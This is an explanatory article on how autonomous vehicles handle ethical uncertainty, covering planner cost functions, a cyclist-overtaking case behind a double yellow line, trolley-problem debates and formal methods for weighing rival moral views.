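# Ethical deliberation under uncertainty in autonomous vehicles

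## How an autonomous vehicle decides and where ethical uncertainty enters

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions. Examples include robotaxis, driverless shuttles, trucks and delivery robots, and private cars that can drive themselves for part of a trip. Software connected to cameras and other sensors steers, brakes and signals. It also makes the small decisions that come up on any trip, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or how long to hold up the traffic behind. Human drivers make these decisions case by case, from habit and experience, whereas engineers make many of them in advance for an autonomous vehicle. Those decisions then apply to every vehicle that runs the same software.

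Some of these questions have no clear answer, either because facts are missing or because people are unsure which value should come first. Regulation does not remove this difficulty. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must also demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. These two requirements usually agree, but they can conflict because otherwise competent drivers sometimes cross a line where the law prohibits it.

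### Levels, domains and fallbacks

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so anyone on board is a passenger. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, except in conditions that a human driver could not manage either. "Autonomous vehicle" roughly covers Levels 3 to 5, although SAE International avoids the word "autonomous",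 partly because it argues that these systems follow algorithms and users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

The limits at Levels 3 and 4 make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a vehicle is built to drive itself. One of the standard's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on prescribed roads. A higher level does not imply a more difficult domain. Airport people movers on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The car also faces more ethical choices, because a people mover hardly ever shares its track with anyone.

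When a vehicle leaves its domain or a part fails, it needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. The manoeuvre should bring it to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Some risk remains because a car standing in a traffic lane is still an obstacle. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after prompting the person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach the stop alone. A remote operator, who advises or directs a vehicle from elsewhere on request, can sometimes help it resume the trip.

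### A cyclist on a narrow road

None of this helps a vehicle that is working properly within its domain but is behind a slow bicycle. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put that case to 18 specialists in automated driving. A vehicle is taking a passenger to work on a two-way road with a solid double yellow line, which the law forbids it to cross. A cyclist ahead is riding at half the vehicle's speed, and the road is so narrow that passing with proper clearance means crossing the line. No legal passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty. The passenger has an important meeting and will be on time if the vehicle keeps its present speed for the remaining 20 minutes.

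*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) traces the case to a real drive with Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which needs a supervising driver. The Delft University of Technology group behind both papers now uses the case as a small test bed.

At least four parties have an interest in what happens. The cyclist wants room when the vehicle passes, but does not want it following closely for minutes on end. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which both a narrow passing gap and prolonged close following raised cyclists' stress, so staying behind is not a neutral choice. The passenger wants to arrive on time and in comfort. Anyone who might come the other way wants to find the lane free, and these people are easy to forget because they are not yet in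 the scene. The lawmaker wants drivers to keep to the line predictably, because others can rely on it much less if each driver may cross it on his or her own assessment of the view ahead.

The stakes depend on the details. At half speed the vehicle loses one minute for every two it spends behind the bicycle. The delay is trivial if the cyclist turns off after two minutes, but a 20-minute trip takes 40 minutes if the cyclist is going all the way to the office. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues therefore vary the time gap to oncoming traffic, the presence of a vehicle behind, the waiting time and the passenger's urgency. The law also varies. One of the 18 specialists pointed out that in the United Kingdom a driver may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

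### From sensing to steering

In a conventional design, the software repeats a loop many times during a single manoeuvre. The sensing stage works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. The prediction stage estimates where the cyclist and everyone else will be over the next few seconds. The planner then compares possible trajectories for those seconds, each consisting of a path and the speed at each point along it, and chooses one. The control stage turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. By then the scene has changed a little, and the loop starts again.

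These steps run on different timescales. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) distinguishes between operational functions, such as steering to stay in a lane, which work in milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as overtaking, which work in seconds. Whether to pass the cyclist is a tactical decision, made by the planner.

A planner compares trajectories by means of costs and constraints. A cost is something to keep low, and a constraint is something a trajectory may not do at all. The planner that Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues used for the cyclist case searches for the path with the lowest total of four weighted terms:

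cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × lack of smoothness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × breach of traffic rules

Each w is a weight that an engineer sets. The constraints in their formulation keep the vehicle in a safe region and within its steering and acceleration limits. The formulation also includes a less common kind of constraint. It scores how well the vehicle's behaviour suits the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets a minimum for each score. When a score drops below its minimum, a supervising program makes the planner look for another trajectory.

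Whether a consideration is treated as a cost or as a constraint can change what the vehicle does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting behind the cyclist adds 40 points of delay and breaks no rule, while passing adds 5 points of delay plus a penalty for crossing the line. If the penalty is 20, passing totals 25 and the vehicle passes; if it is 50, passing totals 55 and the vehicle waits. If the ban on crossing is a constraint, the vehicle waits however long the delay. The mathematics gives no reason to choose one of these settings over another. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues in effect use both methods, since the traffic rule is a cost in their path search and the policymaker's score has a required minimum. That score is 1 while the vehicle keeps to its own side and falls gradually as it moves further over the line, so a small, brief crossing may be acceptable where a deep one is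 not.

Some vehicles use an end-to-end system, a neural network that goes from sensor data straight to driving actions. Any trade-off it makes between delay and crossing the double yellow line is spread across its trained parameters, so no one can look up the weight given to each. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it, but Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues caution that the explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact.

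### Risk as expected harm

Safety usually enters the comparison as risk, meaning expected harm: the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, summed over all the collisions that might happen. Suppose one trajectory brings a 1% chance of a harm of size 50, and another a 10% chance of a harm of size 4. The probabilities are far higher than in normal driving, but they keep the sum short:

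- 0.01 × 50 = 0.5
- 0.10 × 4 = 0.4

A planner that minimises risk takes the second trajectory, even though it is ten times as likely to hurt somebody. But if the true probability of the severe harm is 0.7%, its expected harm is 0.35 and the first trajectory is less risky. Overtaking is a somewhat similar case, in which a head-on collision is unlikely but severe and a knock from an impatient driver behind is more likely but milder. Small errors in prediction can therefore change which manoeuvre looks safer.

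Severity figures require a judgment about how many broken legs are as bad as a death. Crash data can help estimate how often a given impact breaks a leg, but they cannot settle that comparison. The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A trajectory that puts 0.4 on the cyclist scores the same as one that puts 0.4 on the passenger, though many people would not regard the two as equal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

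Factual uncertainty is not knowing what is there, what others will do, or what an action will cause. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote operator looking through the vehicle's cameras sees that it is an empty bag. Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral view, or which ranking of values, is correct.

Better sensing, and better prediction built on it, can reduce factual uncertainty, and sometimes this removes the problem entirely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) describes two vehicles that reach a narrowing of the road together, each aiming to keep going and to avoid a crash. The paper distinguishes real conflicts from those that only seem to exist because of mistaken beliefs. If one vehicle already intends to give way, a clear signal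 is enough to resolve the situation. Similarly, a vehicle that could tell that the cyclist will turn off in 50 metres would have little left to decide.

Even if the vehicle knew all the facts, including that the cyclist would ride straight on for 15 minutes, the oncoming lane would stay empty for the next kilometre, and passing would hurt nobody, it would still be unclear whether it may break the law to save the passenger several minutes. The 18 specialists all saw the same video clip, but only one, the sole specialist in the law of automated vehicles, explicitly held that the vehicle should stay behind. Several others thought it should pass. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the facts, including the local law and whether a human could take the wheel, so the interviews do not isolate moral disagreement. But one participant judged by outcomes regardless of legality,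 and more footage would not obviously have led that person and the legal specialist to agree.

Better sensing can even add moral questions. Once a vehicle can tell a child from an adult, someone has to decide whether it should treat them differently.

### Dilemmas, ambiguous situations and new ones

Much early writing on the ethics of these vehicles dealt with crash dilemmas, in which every available action is expected to harm someone. It often used the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from several people towards one. The cyclist case is an everyday ambiguous situation, in which safety, law, courtesy and speed point to different actions in ordinary traffic. Rakow and colleagues regard classical dilemmas as rare on the road and trade-offs between values as common. Their example is a truck driver who slows down to let another truck finish overtaking, although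 this delays the driver's own delivery and no rule requires it. Crash dilemmas and everyday trade-offs both fit their definition of a value conflict, a situation in which every option compromises some relevant value. They propose writing priorities among values into the operational design domain.

Technical difficulty is a poor guide to ethical difficulty. When another car cuts in sharply, a vehicle may have a fraction of a second to brake, but Suryana, Calvert and colleagues observe that everyone involved in such scenarios gains if it avoids the crash. In the bicycle case, the vehicle has plenty of time, yet the interests of those involved still diverge.

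Situations that are new to the system form another category. Unannounced roadworks can leave a vehicle without a path it can follow, even if everyone agrees on what a good driver would do there. The problem is factual, because the designers did not foresee the layout or the software misreads it. The cyclist, by contrast, is entirely foreseeable and would probably count as a nominal scenario under the Commission's definitions, meaning a non-critical interaction that a vehicle meets in normal operation. The categories can overlap, as when a road worker waves the vehicle across a solid line.

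### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how vehicles should handle such cases and how they do. Philosophical argument shows what a principle commits its supporters to, including in cases that have never occurred. Simulations show how a planner's choices shift when its weights change, but only within the researchers' own traffic model. Researchers can use a formal design to check that a ranking of values yields an answer in every situation the model covers, but not that the ranking is right. Experiments with learned models test whether giving the model a reason changes what it recommends. Surveys and interviews record what people say they would accept, and official rules set out what manufacturers must do. Only records of vehicles in service provide direct evidence of behaviour on real roads, but they are weaker evidence of the reasons for it. A log of a car that waited four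 minutes behind a bicycle may not show whether its planner had weighed the delay against the law or had no way of crossing the line.

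## Philosophical arguments about risk and moral uncertainty

Philosophers writing about autonomous vehicles have concentrated on two problems. The first is which considerations should matter when a vehicle may hurt someone, and in particular whether trolley cases help to identify them. The second is how to choose when unsure which moral view is correct. Arguments about these problems cannot establish how often hard cases arise on the road, but they can show that some objections are weaker than they seem.

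### The argument for trolley cases

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a trolley driver whose brakes fail. The driver can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. She compared this with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept steering the trolley and reject killing the patient, although both acts kill one person to save five. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm, who later wrote about such pairs of cases, call the task of explaining this difference "the trolley problem". Writers on autonomous vehicles usually mean only a single case in which the vehicle must choose between two known harms.

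Patrick Lin argued in 2015 that such choices may now occur on real roads. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, quote him as a leading example of the view they oppose. Lin pointed out that braking is not always the safest response, for instance on a wet road with a truck close behind, and that a passenger may need far longer to take over than a crash allows. A programmer who chose the swerve a year earlier, under no time pressure, lacks the excuse of a startled driver who swerves badly. Lin also used hypothetical cases to show that the amount of harm is not all that matters. A vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists would do less damage by hitting the one with a helmet, but a fleet following this rule would penalise people for wearing helmets.

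Jason Millar added the question of who should decide. In his tunnel problem, from Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), a child trips in the road at the entrance to a narrow tunnel, and the car can either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar regards this as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, with no single right answer. Doctors leave such decisions to patients, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation, and he argues that a manufacturer who imposes an answer practises "paternalism by design". He thinks the need for consent should grow with the seriousness of the decision, as in medicine, so passengers should not choose everything.

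The medical comparison is weakest when someone else's life is at stake. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks his or her own life, whereas a passenger who chooses to drive on kills the child. Millar's argument therefore supports letting people choose to sacrifice themselves, but not someone else. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre notes that Millar would not let buyers choose any "ethics package" they like, so someone other than the buyer has to set limits. Nyholm and Smids add that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate, and so less safe. These objections leave intact Millar's point that engineers do not gain the right to make moral decisions for other people just because they can write the code.

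### How real crashes differ

Nyholm and Smids accept that vehicles need some rule for crashes. In their example, a self-driving car with five passengers meets a heavy truck that has veered into its lane. Staying in the lane would kill the five, and swerving onto the pavement would kill an elderly pedestrian. This resembles a trolley case, except that the outcomes are uncertain. The car's sensors cannot detect the truck's load, so its weight has to be estimated. The truck driver may steer back, or brake half a second before impact. The passengers' chances depend on their seat belts, age and health, and the pedestrian may jump aside. Many people would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but Nyholm and Smids suggest that many would accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. Trolley cases assume certain outcomes, so they give no guidance on where between 1% and 100%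 the answer should change.

The bystander in a trolley case decides alone and immediately, based on a few facts, whereas decisions about a vehicle's software involve manufacturers, regulators, lawyers and citizens, who have time and can consider whatever they think relevant. Discussions of trolley cases also tend to leave out responsibility, which has to be addressed after a real crash. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing someone in front of a trolley, and that teachers tell them to set the question aside.

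Differences in timing and responsibility are reasons to write better trolley cases rather than abandon them, because a philosopher can write both into the story. Nyholm mentions that Kamm did this for timing in 1996, when she imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide beforehand whether it would always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians. A case can likewise specify that one party ran a red light. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both think this matters, since a person whose recklessness caused the danger may have to bear more of the risk. Risk is harder to add, because a case with probabilities is no longer a trolley case in the usual sense.

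### Whether such crashes will happen

Another objection is that vehicles will hardly ever face a dilemma of this kind. In a 2018 paper, Johannes Himmelreich argued that a trolley case requires both a crash that the vehicle cannot avoid and enough control to choose its victim, and that these rarely occur together. At low speed, a vehicle has time to choose, but it can usually stop or would injure its own passenger only lightly. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, it probably has too little control to choose.

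Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues from vehicle dynamics that a real car in a single-vehicle trolley problem always does best to make the most effective emergency stop it can. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar rule on moral grounds. He argues that even someone who would divert the trolley should hold that a car may not swerve around a person in its path if swerving puts others at risk.

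A default of braking hard in the lane is simple, and other road users can predict it. But it is still a moral choice, because it leaves the harm to fall on whoever is in front, or on a motorcyclist following too closely. Anyone who defends it on the grounds that it minimises expected harm also assumes that expected harm is all that matters. Lawlor's version avoids that assumption by giving weight to a distinction from the trolley literature, between failing to save the person in front and endangering someone new.

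Trolley cases are not useless just because they are rare, as *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues against the sceptics. The paper holds that a critic must name a difference that prevents conclusions about these cases from carrying over to crashes. Risk is the best candidate, and Geoff Keeling's defence of trolley cases addresses it directly.

### Ordinary driving and the effect of scale

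Himmelreich proposed paying more attention to mundane traffic situations, such as a crosswalk with a poor view, a left turn across oncoming cars or a busy junction. A human driver approaching the crosswalk judges by feel how much to slow down, whereas an engineer has to decide this for all such crosswalks at once, taking into account the time of day, the neighbourhood and the car behind.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a slightly faster approach saves two seconds and raises the chance of an injury by one in ten million. No individual driver would notice the difference, but over a billion approaches, the faster setting would save about 556,000 hours and injure about 100 more people. Whoever sets the speed is therefore trading injuries for time, even though nobody chooses a victim and no single approach looks like a dilemma.

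An autonomous vehicle that learns from human drivers may copy their discrimination. Studies of yielding have found that drivers treat pedestrians differently by age, race and income. Liability law can also encourage unequal treatment. Where damages for a death depend on the victim's lost income, companies have a financial incentive to make their cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

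Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects that trolley cases present a single fatal choice, while a real vehicle makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty as the scene changes. A collision that is unavoidable now may have been avoidable three seconds ago at a lower speed. This is a strong argument for giving priority to the earlier decisions, since most of the harm a designer can prevent probably depends on them. It does not show that trolley cases are irrelevant to those decisions, because someone still has to decide whether an injury to a pedestrian counts for more than an equal injury to a passenger who chose to ride.

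### Keeling's defence

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that dismissing trolley cases as unrealistic tacitly assumes that a case bears on vehicle design only if vehicles will meet it. He rejects this assumption by analogy with physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes particles that take up no space and bounce without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Keeling argues that a simplified case can similarly isolate how one property of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

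One of Keeling's examples is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the autonomous car brakes, he will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into him, only he will die. A rule of minimising harm requires the car to ram him. Keeling thinks this demands too much, and anyone who agrees has to accept that harm is not the only thing that matters. It also seems to matter whether the car does the harm or merely allows it. The argument works even if no car ever faces this situation, because it challenges a general claim about morality.

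The comparison with gases is limited because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can measure how far a moral verdict departs from the truth as a simple case gets more complicated. This makes trolley cases less useful for deriving traffic principles. It is much less of a problem when they are used as counterexamples, since one good counterexample refutes the claim that only harm matters. Someone who holds that view could still fall back on the weaker claim that minimising harm is a good enough rule for the traffic vehicles actually meet.

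Keeling's answer on risk uses the standard model of decision-making. A vehicle is unsure which of several possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, is the real one. It has a credence, meaning a degree of belief from 0 to 1, in each world, and each action leads to some outcome x in each world. A utility function u gives the moral value of every outcome. The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

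expected utility = cr(ω₁) × u(x₁) + … + cr(ωₙ) × u(xₙ)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian near a crosswalk has a 2% chance of stepping out. Keeping speed loses nothing if the pedestrian stays put and 100 points if the pedestrian steps out, so the expected loss is 2 points. Slowing down loses 1 point either way, so the vehicle should slow down. The probabilities are in cr, and the moral judgment is in u. Keeling holds that trolley cases bear only on u, by helping to identify what makes an outcome better or worse, and that this must be settled before anyone can calculate an expected value.

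This defeats the claim that risk makes trolley cases irrelevant, but it does not fully answer Nyholm and Smids. Someone who holds that it is wrong to kill one person to save five must still decide what to think about a 1% risk of killing. If the prohibition covers every risk, it rules out driving altogether. If it applies only above some threshold, a case with certain outcomes cannot show where that threshold is. Keeling's definition of outcomes helps because it is broad enough to record whether the vehicle killed someone or let them die, but the 10% and 1% versions of the truck case still need separate moral judgments.

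Keeling concedes more on engineering. Some philosophers have written crash algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's, for example, compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action under which the worst-off person has the best chance. Keeling accepts that vehicles will lack the knowledge such algorithms assume, and that explicit rules fit poorly with software that learns from data. He gives trolley cases a different purpose by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, a method for working out what to do. A utilitarian may think that good consequences make acts right and still advise people to cultivate gratitude instead of calculating consequences. Similarly, a principle can guide the people who design a planner without appearing in its code.

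His example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, killing one person may be justified when the event that kills that person also saves a greater number, but not when the killing is only a means of saving them. The principle allows diverting a trolley and forbids pushing a man off a bridge to block it. It also seems to forbid ramming the motorcyclist, whose body would be the means of deflecting the skid.

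The last of the four objections Keeling considers is political. Himmelreich argued that people will never all accept one moral answer, and that society therefore needs a compromise. Keeling agrees that a solution needs wide acceptance but denies that this is enough, because the public might accept an immoral rule. That seems right, though it leaves open who may overrule the public and on what grounds.

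The dispute has since narrowed. Nyholm now thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful, either directly or because listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes, and he recommends it as one method among several. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms but accepts that other uses are appropriate. The objection is a good one because a validation test needs correct answers to compare with, and philosophers designed these cases to be hard to answer. Trolley cases therefore remain a way to criticise principles, but they do not supply test questions, probabilities or instructions for a planner.

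They are also little help with the cyclist on the narrow road, because passing in an empty lane neither kills anyone nor lets anyone die. People disagree there about how much a traffic rule matters when breaking it would probably do no harm, and a designer who has heard both sides may still be unsure.

### Weighing moral views by confidence

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* cites 2017 work by Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, who brought moral uncertainty into the discussion of autonomous vehicles. They argued that programmers who are unsure which moral theory is right must still write the code, so they need a way to decide under that uncertainty. They favoured an approach based on expected value.

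MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this approach at length under the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it, according to a given moral view. For each option, one multiplies every view's score by one's confidence in that view and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = confidence₁ × score₁ + confidence₂ × score₂ + …

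The argument for taking moral uncertainty into account starts from an analogy with factual uncertainty. A driver who is 90% sure that a shape on the road is an empty bag will still steer round it, because it could be a child. If it is sensible to guard against unlikely but serious possibilities when in doubt about facts, it is natural to think the same applies to doubts about values.

In the cyclist case, suppose a designer has 0.6 confidence in an outcome-based view, on which an act's results determine whether it is right, and 0.4 in a rule-based view, on which a driver has a duty to obey traffic law (these numbers are invented).

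| Option | Outcome-based view (0.6) | Rule-based view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 4 | 10 | 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4 |
| Cross the line and pass | 7 | 6 | 4.2 + 2.4 = 6.6 |

Crossing is narrowly the better option. The outcome-based view favours it because the passenger arrives on time and the cyclist no longer has a car close behind. Crossing still scores 6 on the rule-based view, since a brief, careful breach on an empty road is minor.

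### The problem of comparing scales

Now multiply both of the rule-based scores by two. Waiting gets 20 and crossing gets 12, and the totals become:

- waiting: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4
- crossing: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.0

Waiting now has the higher total by a wide margin, although the rule-based view has not changed. It still ranks waiting above crossing, and any further options would keep their relative spacing. The doubling only changes the units, like a switch from metres to half-metres. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit can be compared because a thermometer can carry both scales. Adding scores from two moral views requires a similar comparison, such as whether a four-point gap on the rule-based scale is larger or smaller than a three-point gap on the outcome-based scale, but neither view provides one.

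One reply is to look for a reference point that both views share. Breaking the cyclist's arm, for example, may be a serious wrong on both. A designer could set that wrong at 50 points on each scale and adjust the other scores to fit. This is sensible if the injury is wrong for the same reason on both views. But on the outcome-based view it is wrong because of the pain, and on the rule-based view because it breaches a duty, so the designer needs a further argument to show that the two wrongs are equally large.

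Another reply is to rescale the views so that each has the same influence. Variance voting, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss for views whose scores are not comparable, rescales each view's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread. Doubling all of one view's scores then makes no difference to the result. With only two options, however, every view has the same gap between its better and worse option, so the method reduces to a vote weighted by probability, and the more probable view always wins.

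Suppose the vehicle has a third option: passing slowly, crossing the line only as far as needed to leave a safe gap. This option scores 6 on the outcome-based view, because it takes longer, and 9 on the rule-based view.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | With the rule-based scale doubled | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6.4 | 10.4 | −0.41 |
| Cross fully | 6.6 | 9.0 | +0.09 |
| Cross slightly and slowly | 7.2 | 10.8 | +0.32 |

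The slight crossing scores highest in every column, so here the designer does not need to solve the problem of scales. Searching for more options may sometimes help more than a better theory of how to weigh them. The result depends on the rule-based view treating smaller breaches as less serious. If a stricter version gives every crossing a 6, the slight crossing scores only 6.0 on the original scale and comes last.

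Rescaling also requires a designer to decide which choices to include. If the designer equalises the views separately for each decision, a trivial disagreement about when to signal counts as much as one about endangering a cyclist. Equalising them across many decisions avoids this, but the result then depends on which decisions are included. The situations covered by a vehicle's operational design domain are a natural set to use, though the designer would still have to decide how much each one counts.

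### Favourite theories, votes and parliaments

The rivals to expected choiceworthiness use less information, so they don't need to compare scales. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against two of them. Under "My Favorite Theory", a person acts on the moral view they think most likely to be correct. Under "My Favorite Option", a person chooses the option most likely to be right. With two moral views, the rules agree, and the vehicle would cross fully under either.

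Both rules do poorly when the stakes are uneven. Suppose crossing scores 7 and waiting 6.9 on the outcome-based view, while on the rule-based view crossing is a grave wrong that scores 0 and waiting scores 10. Both rules still recommend crossing, but waiting has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 8.1 to 4.2, if the scales are comparable. MacAskill and Ord conclude that a person should take account of both how probable each moral theory is and how much is at stake on it.

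"My Favorite Theory" also depends on how one counts theories. A designer may notice that the outcome-based view has two versions, one concerned with average delay and the other with the longest delay anyone faces, and give each a credence of 0.3. The rule-based view, at 0.4, is now the favourite, so the vehicle waits, even though neither the road nor the designer's confidence in that view has changed.

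Voting uses more of the information. In a Borda count, each view gives an option one point for every option it ranks below it, and the points are weighted by confidence in that view. This requires only rankings, which suits moral views that do not come with numbers. With waiting and full crossing as the only options, crossing wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But the result can change if the vehicle has two more legal but unhelpful options, such as taking a long detour and pulling over for ten minutes. If the outcome-based view ranks both below waiting, and the rule-based view ranks both between waiting and crossing, crossing gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points and waiting gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Adding two options that neither view ranks first has reversed the result, which is a problem for a planner that may generate hundreds of candidate trajectories. Treating near-identical trajectories as one option would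 help in general, but not in this case, because the detour and the stop are different options.

A moral parliament replaces the count with bargaining between moral views. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea with Ord, proposed imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. To keep a majority from winning everything, they bargain as though each option's chance of winning were proportional to its share of the vote.

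Suppose the 60 outcome-based and 40 rule-based delegates must set a policy for two situations. In one, the cyclist will soon turn off, so crossing gains only 1 point on the outcome-based scale. In the other, the cyclist is going all the way, so crossing gains 6. Crossing loses 4 points on the rule-based scale in either situation. If the delegates left both decisions to a single lottery, with a 60% chance of always crossing and a 40% chance of always waiting, the outcome-based side would expect to gain 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points and the rule-based side would expect to lose 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If they instead agree to cross only when the wait would be long, the outcome-based side gains 6 and the rule-based side loses 4. Both sides do better than they would expect to under the lottery, and they can reach this agreement without comparing the two scales.

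Bargaining between moral views suits vehicles better than it suits people, because a manufacturer sets a policy for thousands of encounters at once, which leaves plenty of room for trades between them. The resulting rule, to wait a while before passing, also resembles what many considerate drivers do. However, a different bargaining procedure can produce a different deal. A designer would have to choose the procedure, and the moral views themselves provide no way to determine which one is fair.

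### Extreme views and the choice of confidences

Expected choiceworthiness has another problem even when the scales are comparable. Let the designer give just 0.01 confidence to a view on which deliberately breaking the law is a catastrophe, with a score of −1,000 for crossing and 0 for waiting. The outcome-based view keeps 0.59 and the rule-based view 0.40, with their original scores:

- waiting: 0.59 × 4 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 6.36
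- crossing: 0.59 × 7 + 0.40 × 6 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −3.47

A view that the designer thinks almost certainly wrong has determined the choice. If its score for crossing were minus infinity, any confidence in it above zero would be enough to rule out crossing. An absolute constraint in a planner works in much the same way. If waiting also scored minus infinity under another extreme view, perhaps because following closely frightens the cyclist, both totals would be minus infinity and the method could not rank the two options.

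MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. Part of their reply is that uncertainty about facts can cause it too, since a tiny chance of an enormous harm can dominate an ordinary calculation in the same way. That is true, but it means an engineer has to prevent the problem in both cases. Variance voting shrinks the extreme view's scale, so that in this example the view has only 1% of the influence and crossing wins again. However, the same rescaling means that a view can no longer carry extra weight when an outcome really is catastrophic. A designer could also ignore views below some level of confidence, but it is hard to justify a cut-off of 1% rather than 0.5% or 2%.

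Someone has to choose how much confidence to place in each view, and small changes can alter the decision. With the original scores, crossing is chosen only if confidence in the outcome-based view is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With the doubled scale, the threshold is 8/11, or about 0.73. Under the original scores, a company that wanted faster trips could get them by entering 0.60 where a more cautious one would enter 0.55, and it would be difficult to prove either figure wrong.

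One way to set an AI system's confidence in different moral outlooks is to use public opinion. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, applied this idea to an imagined society in which AI systems choose transport policy. They fitted a latent class choice model, a statistical method that uses people's choices to identify a small number of groups with different priorities. Each group's share can then represent the system's confidence in that group's moral outlook. A system that used this mixture sometimes chose different policies from one that used a single moral model.

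Setting confidence in a moral view by the share of survey respondents who hold it gives the public a say in the numbers. But that share measures how many people hold the view, whereas confidence is supposed to measure how likely the view is to be correct. If 90% of drivers saw nothing wrong with passing cyclists closely, that would be weak evidence that it was acceptable, and cyclists would have good reason to object to the survey. One can defend using the shares as a fair way to divide influence among citizens who disagree, but this is a political argument, close to Himmelreich's, and it makes the method a form of voting. Letting ethicists or the company set the numbers avoids confusing popularity with truth, but gives a few people influence over everyone on the road.

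### Whether a vehicle deliberates at all

All these methods end in arithmetic that a computer can do. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that a computer doing this arithmetic would not be deliberating. They say it manipulates symbols without understanding their meaning, which its programmers and users supply, and does not know why its designers chose one number over another. Human deliberation draws on upbringing, history and reflection about what a good life or a just society would be, and they hold that an idea such as dignity does not reduce to calculation.

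This could matter in the cyclist case. Suppose the double yellow line is left over from an old road layout, and the danger it once marked has gone. A person who understood the line's purpose would see less reason to respect it, but a planner with a rule-based score of 10 for waiting will keep using 10 until somebody changes it, because the score doesn't include the reasoning behind it.

A designer might dispute the premise that a system made of parts that understand nothing must itself understand nothing. Philosophers of mind disagree about this, given that single brain cells do not understand anything either. More simply, the designer can avoid that dispute by agreeing that the vehicle does not deliberate and saying that people did so beforehand. They chose the moral views, the scores and the confidence levels, and the software carries out their decision. Nyholm and Smids also locate the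 morally important decisions at the planning stage. On this account, the weighted sum records human judgment that a regulator can inspect and criticise, and the people who made that judgment remain responsible for it.

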